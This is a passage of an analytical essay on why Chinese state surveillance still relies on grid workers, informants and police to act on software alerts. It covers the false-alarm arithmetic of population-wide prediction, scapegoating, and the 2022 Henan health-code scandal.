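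The workers go door to door with a phone and record identity numbers, biometric information, occupations, ethnicity, contacts, rental contracts and nearby vegetable stalls. In Bao'an district, they ranked rental buildings partly by how well landlords and tenants had cooperated with them. The rankings went into the landlords' and tenants' social credit records, which could affect their chances of letting or finding a home. All this information goes into a city data platform that the Shenzhen authorities developed with Huawei and Tencent.

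One data worker complained online that nobody in the grid reported anything voluntarily, "so I have to walk around every day". A supervisor checked the work each month and fined workers 300 yuan if they had missed three or more residents. Outsourcing companies employed the data workers, usually on contracts of one to three years. The workers took home 4,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, about half the city's average salary, so a fine took 5 to 7.5 percent of a month's pay.

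Zhao and Douglas-Jones could not do fieldwork because of the pandemic, so they relied on policy documents, company material and online posts. People who write about their jobs on forums may be unhappier than their colleagues. But if the complaint about residents is typical, replacing the door-to-door rounds would take both better software and another way to get tenants to register, such as checking their registration whenever they used a public service.

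### Help and control in the same job

Guo (2024) observed grid workers in Shaanxi province in 2023 and conducted interviews for *Under Watchful Eyes*. Guo found that many neighbourhoods scored the workers each month on a ten-point scale. A worker lost one point for failing to visit "key" residents or update population records, but two to five points for failing to settle a complaint before it turned into collective action. At least by this measure, settling complaints mattered more than collecting data.

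To settle complaints, the workers used what they knew about the people involved. They reassured some residents and promised to look into their problems, and warned others about what would happen if they didn't comply. Guo's statistical analysis found that protests were rarer where there was more surveillance, whether human or digital. But complaints were made less likely to escalate into unrest only by adding human agents, not cameras. Areas that hire many agents may differ in other ways from areas that don't, so I would not put much weight on the exact comparison, but it fits what the agents told Guo about their work.

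Grid workers also provide services. Before the pandemic, they issued the certificates that residents needed to claim a pension or unemployment benefit, handed out birth-control supplies, and sometimes gave free haircuts to the elderly. During lockdowns they coordinated food deliveries. *Grid Managers, the Moral Logic of Guan, and State–Society Dynamics in China*, a preliminary essay written ahead of planned fieldwork, argues against treating these services as a disguise for surveillance. The Chinese verb *guan* can mean both to take care of someone and to control them, and people complained online both when grid workers did too much of it and when they did too little. Service and surveillance probably also help each other, since a resident who needs a pension certificate has a reason to open the door, and the worker who brings it can see who lives there.

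### Police alerts about "key persons"

The police keep their own lists of people to watch, often called "key persons" or the "targeted population". Dui Hua, a human rights organisation, says police intelligence work intensified after the ministry made computerisation a national goal in 2008.

The steps from alert to police action are easiest to follow for drug users, whom the Ministry of Public Security enters in its Dynamic Control System. *No Exit* (2022) describes the system, which alerts the police when someone in it uses an identity document to check into a hotel, travel, register a mobile phone, apply to university, or do business at a bank or government office. The police then typically question the person and test them for drugs. Like many of the IJOP's rules, these alerts require only a list and an identity number, not AI.

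Other lists can work in a similar way. *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025) examined a 2018 handbook with screenshots of a system for the police in Hunan province. The system tracked people's hotel stays, train journeys and flights, and warned officers when "high risk" individuals arrived in their area. An overview screen counted the "ex-convicts", "drug addicts" and "ethnic minorities" living there.

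The police can respond quickly when they want to arrest someone. According to ASPI, the police ministry's newspaper reported in 2020 that a system in Hangzhou matched a man in the street to a known fugitive and officers arrested him within 17 minutes, though a police newspaper would be likely to choose a fast case.

For people who are not fugitives, the follow-up looks more like office work. The best description is in a tender, the Shanghai Public Security Bureau's *Police Station Basic Work Application (2026 Upgrade)*. It covers both the system the city's police stations use now and the changes the bureau wants, so some of the functions are only planned. A separate analysis system supplies warnings about disputes and certain groups of people. After further analysis, these become tasks for named officers, whose phones show the tasks nearest them. The officer deals with the task and enters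 the result. If a risk found by the models is still open after its deadline, the system notifies the unit concerned.

The rules for foreigners are the most specific. If a foreigner's permit expires and isn't replaced within ten working days, the system alerts an officer, who must choose a result: extended, penalised, whereabouts unknown, or other. The system would also generate two checks a month on some temporary residents, including refugees and people from "key countries", if their visas were valid for less than six months. The officer would have to record whether the check was a visit, a phone call or a search of the records, so human follow-up doesn't always involve a visit.

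The Shanghai bureau also wants a numerical grade for released prisoners. An officer would assess each person on 21 factors, ten of them fixed and eleven that can change, by choosing one description for each. A previous conviction for theft, for example, counts as minus 10. The software would add up the scores and assign a level:

| Total score | Risk level |
| --- | --- |
| Below −50 | Very high |
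| −50 to just under −20 | Fairly high |
| −20 to just under 20 | Fairly low |
| 20 or more | Very low |

For anyone in the top two levels, the officer would then decide whether to put them on a stricter list. Listing someone requires a control plan, and leaving them off requires a written reason. The software does little more than addition. An officer who knew the thresholds could probably move a borderline case above or below one by choosing a different description.

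Some grades are simpler still. For one group, which the bureau identifies only by initials, a police officer or neighbourhood official visits each person, takes a photograph, and rates the risk as high, medium or low. The Japan Times (2024) described a Beijing police station with a sheet of paper on the wall for every building in an apartment complex. Green meant that a household was trustworthy, yellow that it needed attention, and orange that it required "strict control". An officer marked a third-floor apartment yellow by hand.

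Pudong's police want a more formal procedure for following up incidents. The technical requirements in their June tender for the *Digital Policing Early-Warning and Control System* (2026) set out the steps. The officer who receives a case signs for it, and can then report a result, pass the case to a higher level or send it back. If the result is not good enough, the case can go back for more work. The system also counts overdue cases. One module is titled "morning analysis, midday dispatch, evening review", which recalls the twice-daily meetings in Xinjiang.

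Similar plans exist outside Shanghai. The Luoyang Public Security Bureau (2024), in Henan province, signed a contract for a platform that would issue work orders through a single channel, with measurable tasks and a module for appraising performance.

### What AI models add

The police want newer AI models in large part to help with paperwork and dispatch. In Pudong, AI would tag and dispatch incoming incidents automatically, though staff could still do this by hand. A language model would draft reports on incident trends, and other models would look for places with frequent police calls or incidents involving threats, knives or petrol. The Shanghai bureau wants AI to recognise disputes, extract the details, warn about people who may pose a risk, and guide officers through their tasks.

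Grid workers' reports also supply material for these models. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, found a series of patents for feeding such reports into AI systems. Huawei, for instance, has applied to patent a way to work out exactly where a grid worker took a photograph.

The evidence for the different uses varies a good deal in strength:

| Use | Who | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
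| Processing city data with DeepSeek | Hangzhou's City Brain | Official announcement, February 2025 |
| Recognising disputes and guiding officers through tasks | Shanghai police | Tender for a 2026 upgrade |
| Tagging and sending out incidents, drafting reports | Pudong police | Tender, June 2026; trial operation due in the seventh month of the contract |
| Finding patterns in grid workers' reports | Inspur, a technology company | Patent, July 2024 |
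| Sending grid workers real-time warnings | Sichuan University | Patent, March 2025 |
| Patrolling residential areas with robots | Wuxi police | Plan reported in state media, August 2026 |

Only the first of these is a claim that a system is already in use, and the city itself made it. Pudong's system is unlikely to start before 2027, given its timetable.

One of the patents shows how much such a model might still depend on people. A university in Chongqing designed a system to assess the risk posed by petitioners. It would use cameras and noise sensors to detect heightened emotion when petitioners met officials, but it would also count someone as high risk for having no steady job for over a year, or for reportedly not leaving home for seven days or more. The report that someone had stayed home would seem most likely to come from a neighbour or a grid worker.

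In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, said its programme for spreading AI through the economy and society would include a security system in which AI and humans work together, according to China Media Project. *AI-empowered safety* describes a similar idea from the Wuxi police, in which robots would patrol on their own and report incidents to a command centre, while officers watched through augmented-reality glasses and directed the response remotely.

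The Zhangjiang project goes further, because the town wanted its platform to "intelligently enforce the law" against illegal parking, unlicensed street vendors and badly parked bicycles without an officer on the spot. ASPI could not establish how this works in practice, but suggests that the system might identify a vehicle's owner and issue a fine electronically. Unlike a parking fine, which a computer can issue by itself, a drug test or an arrest still requires someone to go to the person.

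## The view that software cannot do the work alone

The simplest explanation for China's use of human enforcers is that the state cannot do the work without them. Minxin Pei makes the fullest case for this in his book *The Sentinel State* (2024). In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he argued that the "backbone" of the surveillance system is labour and organisation, rather than the facial recognition and big data that press coverage tends to emphasise. In his view, technology has greatly increased what the Party can see but has many blind spots, so local officials and informants still have to do most of the daily work, such as finding out where a watched person is.

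### Informants and watch lists

Pei worked mainly from yearbooks, in which most of China's nearly 3,000 counties and districts report on their year's work, including law enforcement. Pei used figures that local authorities let slip to estimate that the most common type of informant, the *xinxiyuan*, makes up 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people. That is five to eight for every uniformed police officer, not counting the more specialised informants whom the police recruit themselves.

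Pei told Behuniak (2024), in *Professor Minxin Pei on his book "The Sentinel State"*, that some local reports suggest about 60 percent of these informants never report anything, and that only about a quarter of the information from the rest is passed on. In an interview with Cheung (2024), *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, he said about 3 percent of the information informants provide is "enemy intelligence", such as the activities of a dissident or a follower of the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. The rest is about what is going on in society and where trouble might start.

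The people under routine watch are on two lists:

| | Key Population | Key Individuals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who runs it | The police | Local authorities, probably under the political and legal affairs commissions |
| Who is on it | Mostly former prisoners (for five years after release), drug users and Falun Gong members | Frequent petitioners, former soldiers, Falun Gong members and underground religious believers, among others |
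| Pei's estimate of its size | About 5 million | 15 to 50 percent larger |
| Political targets | About 3 percent | Unknown, but Pei suspects many more |

Pei puts the total for the two lists at 8 to 12 million people in the interview with Behuniak and at 7.3 to 12.7 million in China Leadership Monitor. The separate estimates in the table add up to 10.75 to 12.5 million, so the upper part of both ranges looks more likely. Either way, the lists cover slightly under 1 percent of the population.

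The political police could not watch that many people alone. Pei told Barboza (2022), in *Minxin Pei on the Biggest Misperception about China's Surveillance State*, that a county or district bureau has about 10 to 15 officers for this work. That would be 30,000 to 45,000 officers nationwide, so Pei's guess of 100,000 in total seems to include many staff at higher levels. Around sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the national legislature, local authorities may assign five people to one target. Doing that for just the 3 percent of the Key Population whom the police class as political threats would take about 750,000 people.

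This is good evidence that Chinese surveillance uses an enormous amount of labour, but weaker evidence that labour matters more than technology. That is because Pei could count people from the yearbooks, but they contain little about what the software does, and he acknowledges that the technical details are highly classified. The government was also more open in the 1990s and early 2000s, before the police had much AI.

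Pei's thesis also doesn't explain who handles alerts. Most informants supply information and don't respond to alerts, so their numbers can't explain why an official visits a household that software has flagged. The reason for the visit depends on whether the software lacks good enough data, good enough inferences from the data, or the ability to do something in person.

### Missing, separate and invented data

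Pei told Cheung that a mask or hat makes it hard for cameras to recognise a face, and that foil around a phone stops the police from tracking it. The cameras also need constant cleaning because China is dusty. But evading one kind of sensor may not be enough. In an excerpt from another of Pei's essays, on The Living Library, protesters hid their faces with masks and hats, but the police used location data from their phones to find them, and mass arrests followed. Someone who covers their face and also leaves their phone at home is harder to trace, and an official may have to go and ask their family or neighbours.

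Disconnected records are a more routine problem. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) describes how cities and provinces bought technology from different firms, so their systems do not always work together. Even within one city, police software is often incompatible with that of other services. The authorities have begun to share data across provincial borders in the regions around Beijing and Shanghai, which together have about 283 million people, but in 2025 information from Tibet still had to pass through layers of officials. According to NetAskari, the police had long collected more data than they could process, so having more did not necessarily help.

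Officials can fill some of these gaps, but they also put false data into the system. In *The Human Level of China's Security State*, Li (2023) reports that a township cadre said visiting every household in a large rural grid would leave no time for other work. The cadre made up the entries instead, having realised that "no one would ever use or verify the information". In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a more political motive for false reporting. Officials may hide incidents if their superiors want stability, or exaggerate threats if their superiors want vigilance.

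Poor data is therefore an ambiguous argument for keeping people, because the cadres who could check the data can also invent it. Weber thinks China's leaders want information straight from cameras and sensors because cadres may falsify their reports to win promotion.

### Weak inference and false alarms

Even with complete data, software can be bad at interpreting it. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects, but much less reliable at searching millions of ordinary people for the few who might cause trouble. Pei similarly thinks the whole system can monitor known threats but cannot predict unknown ones.

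In the autumn of 2024, for example, tens of thousands of students in Henan province took to cycling 65 kilometres from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng at night. The authorities had cameras and drones to monitor the rides for weeks, Weber writes, but they failed to predict how many more riders would come, and they abruptly stopped the rides in early November.

A correct observation about one person can also have several explanations. The New York Times found a case in northern China in which software alerted the police to a man who often entered a residential compound with different companions. An estate agent showing flats could produce the same pattern, but the police investigated and discovered that the man was part of a pyramid scheme.

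When real targets are rare, such ambiguity leads to a very large number of false alarms. Suppose that a system scans 13 million people, roughly the number of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang, and that 1 in 10,000 is a real target. There are then 1,300 targets and 12,998,700 other people. Suppose also that the system catches 99 percent of the targets and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else. It produces:

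- 1,287 true alerts (99 percent of 1,300), while missing 13 targets
- 129,987 false alarms (1 percent of 12,998,700)

Only 1,287 of the 131,274 alerts, or 0.98 percent, are correct, so an official who followed up a hundred alerts would find about one target. The numbers are invented, but *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* uses the same proportions, one threat in 10,000 people and 99 percent accuracy, to argue that population-wide prediction will always overwhelm the police with false alarms.

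The result depends heavily on how often the system flags the wrong people, because there are almost 10,000 of them for every target. If it still catches 99 percent of targets, the figures change as follows:

| Share of other people wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent | 129,987 | 1 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 12,999 | 9 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 1,300 | 50 percent |
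| 0.001 percent | 130 | 91 percent |

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That is true of the formula but seems too strong as a prediction, since a better model could move the system down the table. Such an improvement would be difficult because the model would have few confirmed cases to learn from, and people who know what triggers an alert can use coded language or stop carrying a phone. The police could also reduce false alarms by setting a higher threshold for an alert, but then they would miss more targets, a trade-off Anastasopoulos and Lian call the "autocrat's calibration dilemma".

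### What a human check adds and what it costs

Sending someone to check can make the list of suspects much more accurate. Suppose officials follow up all 131,274 alerts in the example, clearing 95 percent of the innocent people but also wrongly clearing 5 percent of the targets. About 6,500 innocent people and 1,223 targets remain under suspicion. The share of real targets rises from 1 percent to nearly 16 percent, although about five out of six people still on the list are innocent.

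The check has this effect only if the official learns something that is not already in the system. Officials of any rank can do this by visiting a home about its electricity use, but not by rereading the same meter record.

In Xinjiang the checking exhausted the officials who did it. One official, quoted in Human Rights Watch's 2019 study, said colleagues had "worked so hard" to meet the IJOP's demands that "their eyes are so tired and reddened". They could hardly refuse, because under the Strike Hard Campaign the authorities also detained officials they considered disloyal, and those from ethnic minorities were at particular risk. Human Rights Watch questioned how long the authorities could keep up so many labour-intensive investigations, and thought they might later collect some of the information automatically.

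It is hard to say how much of this work came from alerts. If one official had needed an hour to handle each of the 1.87 million people flagged for using Zapya, the 200,000 cadres on home visits could have handled them all in a little over nine hours each. The strain probably came from many kinds of alert combined with constant data collection and two meetings a day. If so, a more accurate alert system would have relieved only part of it.

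Tired or bored people also check badly. Li observed security guards at eight subway stations in Beijing, where passengers walk through a body scan and put their bags through an X-ray machine. The guards were properly watching the X-ray screen at only four stations. The guards doing body scans didn't stop anyone at any of the eight, even when the metal detector beeped. The detector is a simple alert system that gives many false alarms, presumably because most beeps come from keys and phones, and the guards had stopped responding to it.

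Police officers have the same problem with tasks they consider pointless. An officer near a tourist site in Beijing told Li that the hourly quota for random identity checks was busywork that took time from helping people. The officer had three police assistants but did not trust them to do even that. Pei says the police also dislike the Key Population programme because of all the visits and paperwork. Human checking can therefore be much more thorough on paper than in practice, and the 95 percent in the example above may be too high.

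### Work that needs a person

Even if every alert were right, officers would still have to bring people to a police station. Knowing where someone is also does not reveal everything on their phone. Nurmuhemmet, a former Xinjiang resident, told Human Rights Watch that police officers stopped his car, demanded his phone, plugged it into a device and returned it after five minutes. The device searched the phone, but the officers had to get it from him first.

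Other jobs depend on a relationship. Pei says the basic tasks of the political police are to recruit informants, coordinate surveillance and investigate important targets. An officer can recruit someone by using the Party's power over jobs and opportunities to offer rewards or hint at punishment. The informant can then go where cameras are of little use. According to a police gazette from Shaanxi province that Pei described to Cheung, about 10 percent of the informants recruited by the police infiltrate suspected gangs, dissident groups and underground churches. Another 40 percent watch places such as railway stations and shopping malls, and the remaining half pass on what they have heard when their handlers ask.

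Watching public places looks like the easiest of these tasks to give to cameras. Infiltration would be much harder, at least when the group meets in person and its members know each other.

Persuasion is another part of the job. Pei told Barboza that in the 1990s officials would take dissidents out to dinner to check on them or warn them, whereas now they just jail them. But the Party still wants its local workers to calm people down. Li points to Xi Jinping's promotion of the "Fengqiao Experience", a practice from 1960s Zhejiang in which local people monitored and re-educated supposed class enemies instead of having them arrested or killed. In its modern form, local workers settle disputes before they grow into protests. Li argues that Xi sees these workers as irreplaceable because they give the regime a human face, and that technology is only supposed to help them.

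This argument adds a political reason to the practical one. A chatbot might propose a sensible settlement between two neighbours, but the Party would get less credit for caring about them than if an official had come to listen. The argument is about what Xi wants, but the cadres Li interviewed were less enthusiastic. One said that cadres studied Fengqiao in meetings and cursed it as soon as they came out.

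During the pandemic, the state combined technology with human enforcement. Health codes classified people as green, yellow or red, and phone tracking showed where they had been. But Pei told Parete (2024) in *China's Sentinel State* that locking down a housing block also took grid workers, and that facial recognition was of little use when everyone was indoors. Pei thinks about half the population obeyed out of self-interest, so the effort did not test what the state could do against general resistance. Places with the same tools also used them differently. *The Social Foundation of Digital Control* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) compares four urban and rural communities during the pandemic and argues that studies of the central state's capacity overlook crucial differences at the grassroots.

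The health codes also let officials restrict people without sending anyone to their homes. In 2022, when customers of several rural banks in Henan wanted to travel to protest about their frozen savings, local officials reportedly stopped them by turning their codes red. A person still had to decide to misuse the system. But the amount of work that must be done in person depends partly on what the authorities are trying to do, since keeping someone off a train takes much less of it than questioning them.

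### What better models could change

Automation can probably advance furthest with data. *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream* (Vivian Wang, 2025) describes a police technology conference in Beijing that year, where one company promoted electricity meters that detect abnormal use and door locks that can tell whether someone unauthorised has entered a rented home. Another company, iFlytek, said its software could recognise when an emergency caller was describing a crime indirectly. Wang found it hard to tell how many of the products worked and how many were hype. But an electricity meter that could identify individual appliances would provide much of the information the IJOP official went to ask for in 2017, when most alerts came from simple rules.

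Better models could also combine more evidence before sending an alert, which would reduce false alarms. Neither improvement would enable software to physically detain anyone. If the technical explanation is right, visits made just to collect facts should gradually end, and most of the remaining visits should be for persuasion, searches and arrests.

The false-alarm argument holds only if the authorities mind detaining innocent people. In Xinjiang, however, official documents said that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken", and Human Rights Watch concluded that the aim was to detain as many "untrustworthy" people as possible. Authorities with that aim have little reason to pay for careful checks.

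Inzhu, whose husband often travelled back to Xinjiang from abroad, told Human Rights Watch that the authorities found WhatsApp on his phone. He explained that new phones in the country where he lived came with it already installed. They asked for a receipt to check this, and Inzhu sent one, but shortly afterwards they still took him to a political education camp.

The scale of detention supports the same conclusion. In the invented example, detaining everyone flagged, without any checks, would mean about 131,000 detentions. Credible estimates for Xinjiang went as high as a million. Human checks may have spared some people, but they did not reduce the list to a small number of likely terrorists.

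Whether an alert is a false alarm also depends on what the state is looking for. Nearly every alert about a file-sharing app is false if the target is a future bomber, but nearly every one is true if the target is anyone who uses the app, which leaves officials little to check. The need to filter out mistakes therefore does not explain well why Xinjiang used officials at the height of the campaign. It is a more plausible explanation in the rest of China, where wrongly restricting large numbers of people can provoke the kind of anger that the health codes did. The need for someone to carry out detentions applies in both places.

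### Pei's critics

Alrawi (2024), in *Pei's Sentinel State*, finds Pei's argument robust but wishes the book drew on theories of surveillance, including the "chilling effect", in which people restrain themselves because they think someone may be watching. The omission matters because this effect makes it harder to claim that informants matter more than cameras, or the reverse. Alison Sile Chen-Zhao, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Vivian Wang that surveillance does not have to be very accurate to have the desired effect, as long as people believe in it. Pei makes a similar point about the 60 percent of informants who report nothing, who still deter people because nobody knows who they are. By the same reasoning, a camera that doesn't work can also deter people.

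Weber challenges Pei more directly. He expects surveillance technology's dependence on human enforcers to be temporary, though he accepts that it has so far lacked "limbs", that it needs police to check on people in person, and that intimidation works best when someone knocks on the door. AI agents, which are software that can act as well as recommend actions, could cancel a dissident's train booking or block payments for transport, and drones, self-driving cars and humanoid robots could eventually take over the physical work. In March 2025 the technology company Lenovo introduced a city management system that can carry out decisions, starting in Yichang and Wuyishan.

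Much of this is still a forecast. Weber presents his most detailed account of AI agents punishing protesters as hypothetical, and when he wrote, people in the two cities were still setting the goals and approving crucial decisions. He makes a stronger case that AI's limited ability to act physically reflects the limits of current machines and is not a permanent feature of Chinese rule.

Pei had already answered the broader version of this argument in 2024, when Parete asked him whether technology or people mattered more. He replied that people use the technology, that simple countermeasures can defeat it, and that combining the two works best. He told Kuo that other dictatorships could buy China's equipment but would not get the same results without the Party's organisation. This position is more moderate than calling labour the backbone. It would still hold if much of the work were automated,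 because even a police force with many robots would need someone to decide whom to watch and to make dozens of agencies cooperate.

Weber also reports a police maxim that AI should provide "digital assistants, not digital deciders". Under current rules, police robots may identify suspicious behaviour but may not arrest anyone. Officers defend the human role by arguing that machines lack their emotional intelligence and their ability to manage a complex crisis. The ban on arrests, however, restricts what robots are allowed to do, so it could stay in place even after they became able to detain someone.

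## The view that people are kept to take the blame

If only an officer may make an arrest, there is always an officer to blame for a wrongful one. This suggests another reason for keeping people between the software and the public. When a detention causes outrage, leaders can say the official misjudged the case or exceeded their powers, punish that official, and keep using the system. If the arrest were fully automatic, they would have to defend it or admit that a system they had bought and praised was at fault.

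This view is a hypothesis when applied to AI-assisted policing in China. It combines research on accidents involving automated machines with research on how Chinese governments avoid blame for repression. Neither body of research was designed to explain why officers follow up alerts.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An operator who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology at their own expense.

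One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water level in the reactor. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a Los Angeles Times headline attributed the accident primarily to human error. It later emerged that the plant's managers had known about a troublesome filter for weeks and had kept the reactor running. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off. Still, the local police chief suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

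The official whom the IJOP sent to ask about unusual electricity use was in a similar position. If the police then detained an innocent family, the app's log would make it much easier to identify the person who referred them than the person who decided what counted as unusual.

But Elish's concept describes who gets blamed, not why that person was there. She writes that a human may become a crumple zone "accidentally or intentionally". The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, were in the control room to run the plant, not to take the blame for a meltdown.

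She also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the public heard about the overdoses, nearly two years after the first one, inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones tend to form immediately after a highly publicised accident, which is a problem for applying the idea to a secret system.

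### How Chinese leaders disown repression

The second body of research does deal with motives. Cai (2008), in *Power Structure and Regime Resilience*, argues that China's central leaders benefit from several levels of government below them. The centre gives local authorities conditional freedom to handle protests, so it can avoid the blame when they use repression. Central rules make this easier. According to Cai, a 1998 directive prohibits force against peaceful protesters whose demands are legitimate and not political. A county that sends police against such people breaks the directive, and Beijing can choose whether to enforce it. In several legal cases, Beijing knew of the problem and refused to intervene because provincial leaders were involved.

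Lynette Ong, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, studies local governments that hire outsiders, often men without regular jobs, to threaten, shove and beat people. "If things go wrong, they can blame someone else," she told Macdonald (2023). In an article for Good Authority, she writes that in more than 2,200 land seizures and housing demolitions she analysed, hired men were more likely than police or officials to be violent, but less likely to provoke protest. They usually came at night or early in the morning, and residents could not prove who had sent them. When they killed or badly hurt someone, higher officials tended to step in and find a scapegoat, and in some cases the central government removed the local mayor.

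Saving money is another motive. Ong (2018) argues that weak states hire thugs mostly to increase their coercive power, while strong states do it to evade responsibility. Hiring them can backfire because the government has little control over them. In *Outsourcing Coercion and Social Control*, Ong notes that their excessive violence often wins sympathy for the victims and strengthens resistance.

Ong's hired men are useful because nobody can identify them, whereas an officer who acts on an alert has a uniform and a police number, and the system records who handled the alert. Leaders can use that officer as a scapegoat, but they gain very little deniability. If deniability were the main aim, Ong's findings would suggest sending unidentified contractors to people's homes. Grid workers are a little closer to such contractors, since neighbourhood committees often employ them on contract, but they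 are supposed to be familiar faces.

Ong has since extended her work to technology in *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* (2026), which examines private companies that monitor and steer online opinion for the authorities. She explains the outsourcing mainly by the companies' technical precision and the profits they can make, so even the closest extension of her theory to digital surveillance doesn't depend much on blame.

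### The red codes in Henan

The best-documented case in China of people being blamed for the abuse of a digital control system comes from Henan province in 2022. The system was the health code, a colour-coded phone pass used during the pandemic. A red code, meant for infected people and their close contacts, barred its holder from public transport and most public places.

In April that year, four rural banks in Henan stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. Depositors from across China began travelling to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money, and some planned to gather there on 13 June. Several told Luo (2022) that their codes had been green when they left home and turned red when they scanned in at Zhengzhou's main station. According to Global Times, a state-run newspaper, others' codes turned red at home after they scanned a picture of a station's code that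 someone had shared in a chat group.

The health code system made this easy. Thornton's *Grid Meets Web* explains that local governments could change the rules that produced the codes and choose what data to enter. Officials in Suzhou, for example, had the software modified to track "key populations" around the city. Zhengzhou's officials therefore needed only a list of depositors and someone with access to the system.

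The city's discipline inspectors announced an investigation on 17 June and published their findings five days later. As China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports, they found that 1,317 depositors had received red codes, of whom 446 had come to Henan and 871 were outside the province. They punished five people:

| Person | Position | Role | Punishment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
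| Feng Xianbin | Second-tier leader of the city's Political and Legal Affairs Commission and a department head in its epidemic command centre | Made the decision | Dismissed from Party and government posts |
| Zhang Linlin | Head of the city's Communist Youth League and Feng's deputy in the command centre | Made the decision | Serious Party warning and demotion |
| Chen Chong | Official, apparently responsible for managing health codes | Carried it out | Serious demerit |
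| Zhao Yong | Official, apparently responsible for social stability | Carried it out | Demerit |
| Yang Yaohuan | Deputy manager of Zhengzhou Big Data Development, a company | Carried it out | Demerit |

The inspectors said Feng and Zhang were mainly responsible and called the affair a typical abuse of power. Caixin's *Local Officials Punished for Abusing China's Health Code System* (2022) also names these two as the decision-makers.

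The findings blamed nobody above Feng. According to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, the announcement said that Feng and Zhang had acted "without authorization", which cleared their superiors. It did not explain how the two had obtained the banks' customer data. This omission matters because whoever supplied the data may have known what it was for. A lawyer told Sixth Tone that the penalties were internal to the Party and that any legal liability would need further investigation. China Daily says the inspectors also applied the law on disciplining public officials, but neither report mentions criminal charges.

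The central government then distanced itself. Zhang Zhihao (2022), in *Authorities adamant that health codes must be used for COVID prevention only*, quotes a National Health Commission official who said, two days after the punishments, that the codes should be used only for that purpose. This closely matches what Cai describes. Thornton adds that Beijing itself had given local authorities these powers, and that they faced sanctions if they seemed to be slacking on its zero-Covid policy.

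Two years after taking the blame, Zhang Linlin became Party secretary of Zhengzhou's culture and tourism bureau. Caixin's *Career Rehabilitation of Punished Chinese Officials Raises Eyebrows* (2024), which describes her appointment, reports that other disgraced officials also returned to office and that some were later promoted. Officials who expect to be forgiven have less reason to refuse a risky order or to name whoever gave it. Such leniency could help a system of scapegoats last, though it could equally reflect a shortage of experienced officials or the influence of friends.

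The Henan case is much weaker support for the idea of a moral crumple zone. Feng and Zhang had real control because they gave the order, and they received the heaviest punishments. The people nearest the software received lighter ones. Only one detail faintly fits Elish's pattern. Chen, who seems to have managed the codes, was punished more severely than Zhao, who seems to have worked on the security side.

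The case also shows that leaders can find someone to blame without sending an enforcer to the door. Software stopped most of these depositors, and staff at stations and other entrances checked the result. The inspectors did not blame those staff, but five people who had ordered or made the change. Any automated system has such people behind it, so the need for a scapegoat cannot by itself explain why a police officer has to visit a home.

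### Blaming the software

Before any official was blamed, Zhengzhou's 12345 hotline attributed the first red codes to problems in a "big data" database, according to a commentary in the Chinese edition of Global Times. That explanation did not fit the facts well. Depositors said that people travelling with them who had no money in the banks had kept their green codes, and some depositors' phones showed quarantine after arrival from abroad as the reason for the red code. The commentary observed that the codes seemed to have hit the depositors precisely, and warned that the government would lose more credibility the longer people suspected abuse.

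Some depositors' health codes turned red again on 7 and 8 July, about two weeks after the punishments. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) describes a woman in Shandong province whose code was red at six in the morning. She called the Zhengzhou hotline two hours later, and the code turned green within minutes. The city's data bureau blamed "technical issues" during an upgrade and said it had fixed them by eight o'clock. Her experience fits that explanation, but it also fits a deliberate restriction that staff lifted whenever someone complained. One depositor told Sixth Tone that around 400 of them had planned to arrive in Zhengzhou that day. Global Times' *Authority in C.China Henan cites 'switch of systems'* (2022) reports a similar explanation from the provincial health commission's hotline.

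A commentary in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, called for severe punishment of the person in charge, not just a quiet correction. So officials can blame the software, but the excuse is unconvincing when the supposed error affects exactly the people the authorities want to stop. It might work better for a single false alarm, where nobody else can see a pattern.

Using hired men worked no better that month. When more than a thousand depositors protested outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch, men in white shirts dragged them down the steps while uniformed police watched. Ong could not confirm who the men were, but argues that because the police were present, the authorities could not plausibly deny involvement. The Henan authorities promised to return some of the money.

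In Xinjiang, an individual officer could also use the system as an excuse. The officer who told Alim that the list was updated daily was in effect attributing the decision to the system, but may simply have been telling the truth.

James Mulvenon, an American specialist in classified Chinese documents, makes a stronger claim in the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) report on the China Cables, the leak that included the 2017 IJOP bulletins. He says that the platform substitutes AI for human judgement and "infantilizes" the people who carry out its instructions. That is an outside expert's interpretation, and testimony from Xinjiang police would be much better evidence that officers felt relieved of responsibility. Officers did have a motive to defer to an alert, because the authorities punished officials they considered too lenient.

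### Secrecy and other scapegoats

Leaders need a scapegoat most when the public learns of an abuse, but the authorities in Xinjiang worked hard to prevent that. The bulletins and the manual for running the camps were marked "secret", and the manual included instructions for hiding the camps' existence. When the China Cables came out in 2019, the Chinese government could have blamed local officials for going too far, but it defended the policy. It called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news" and said that the "training centres" had made Xinjiang safer.

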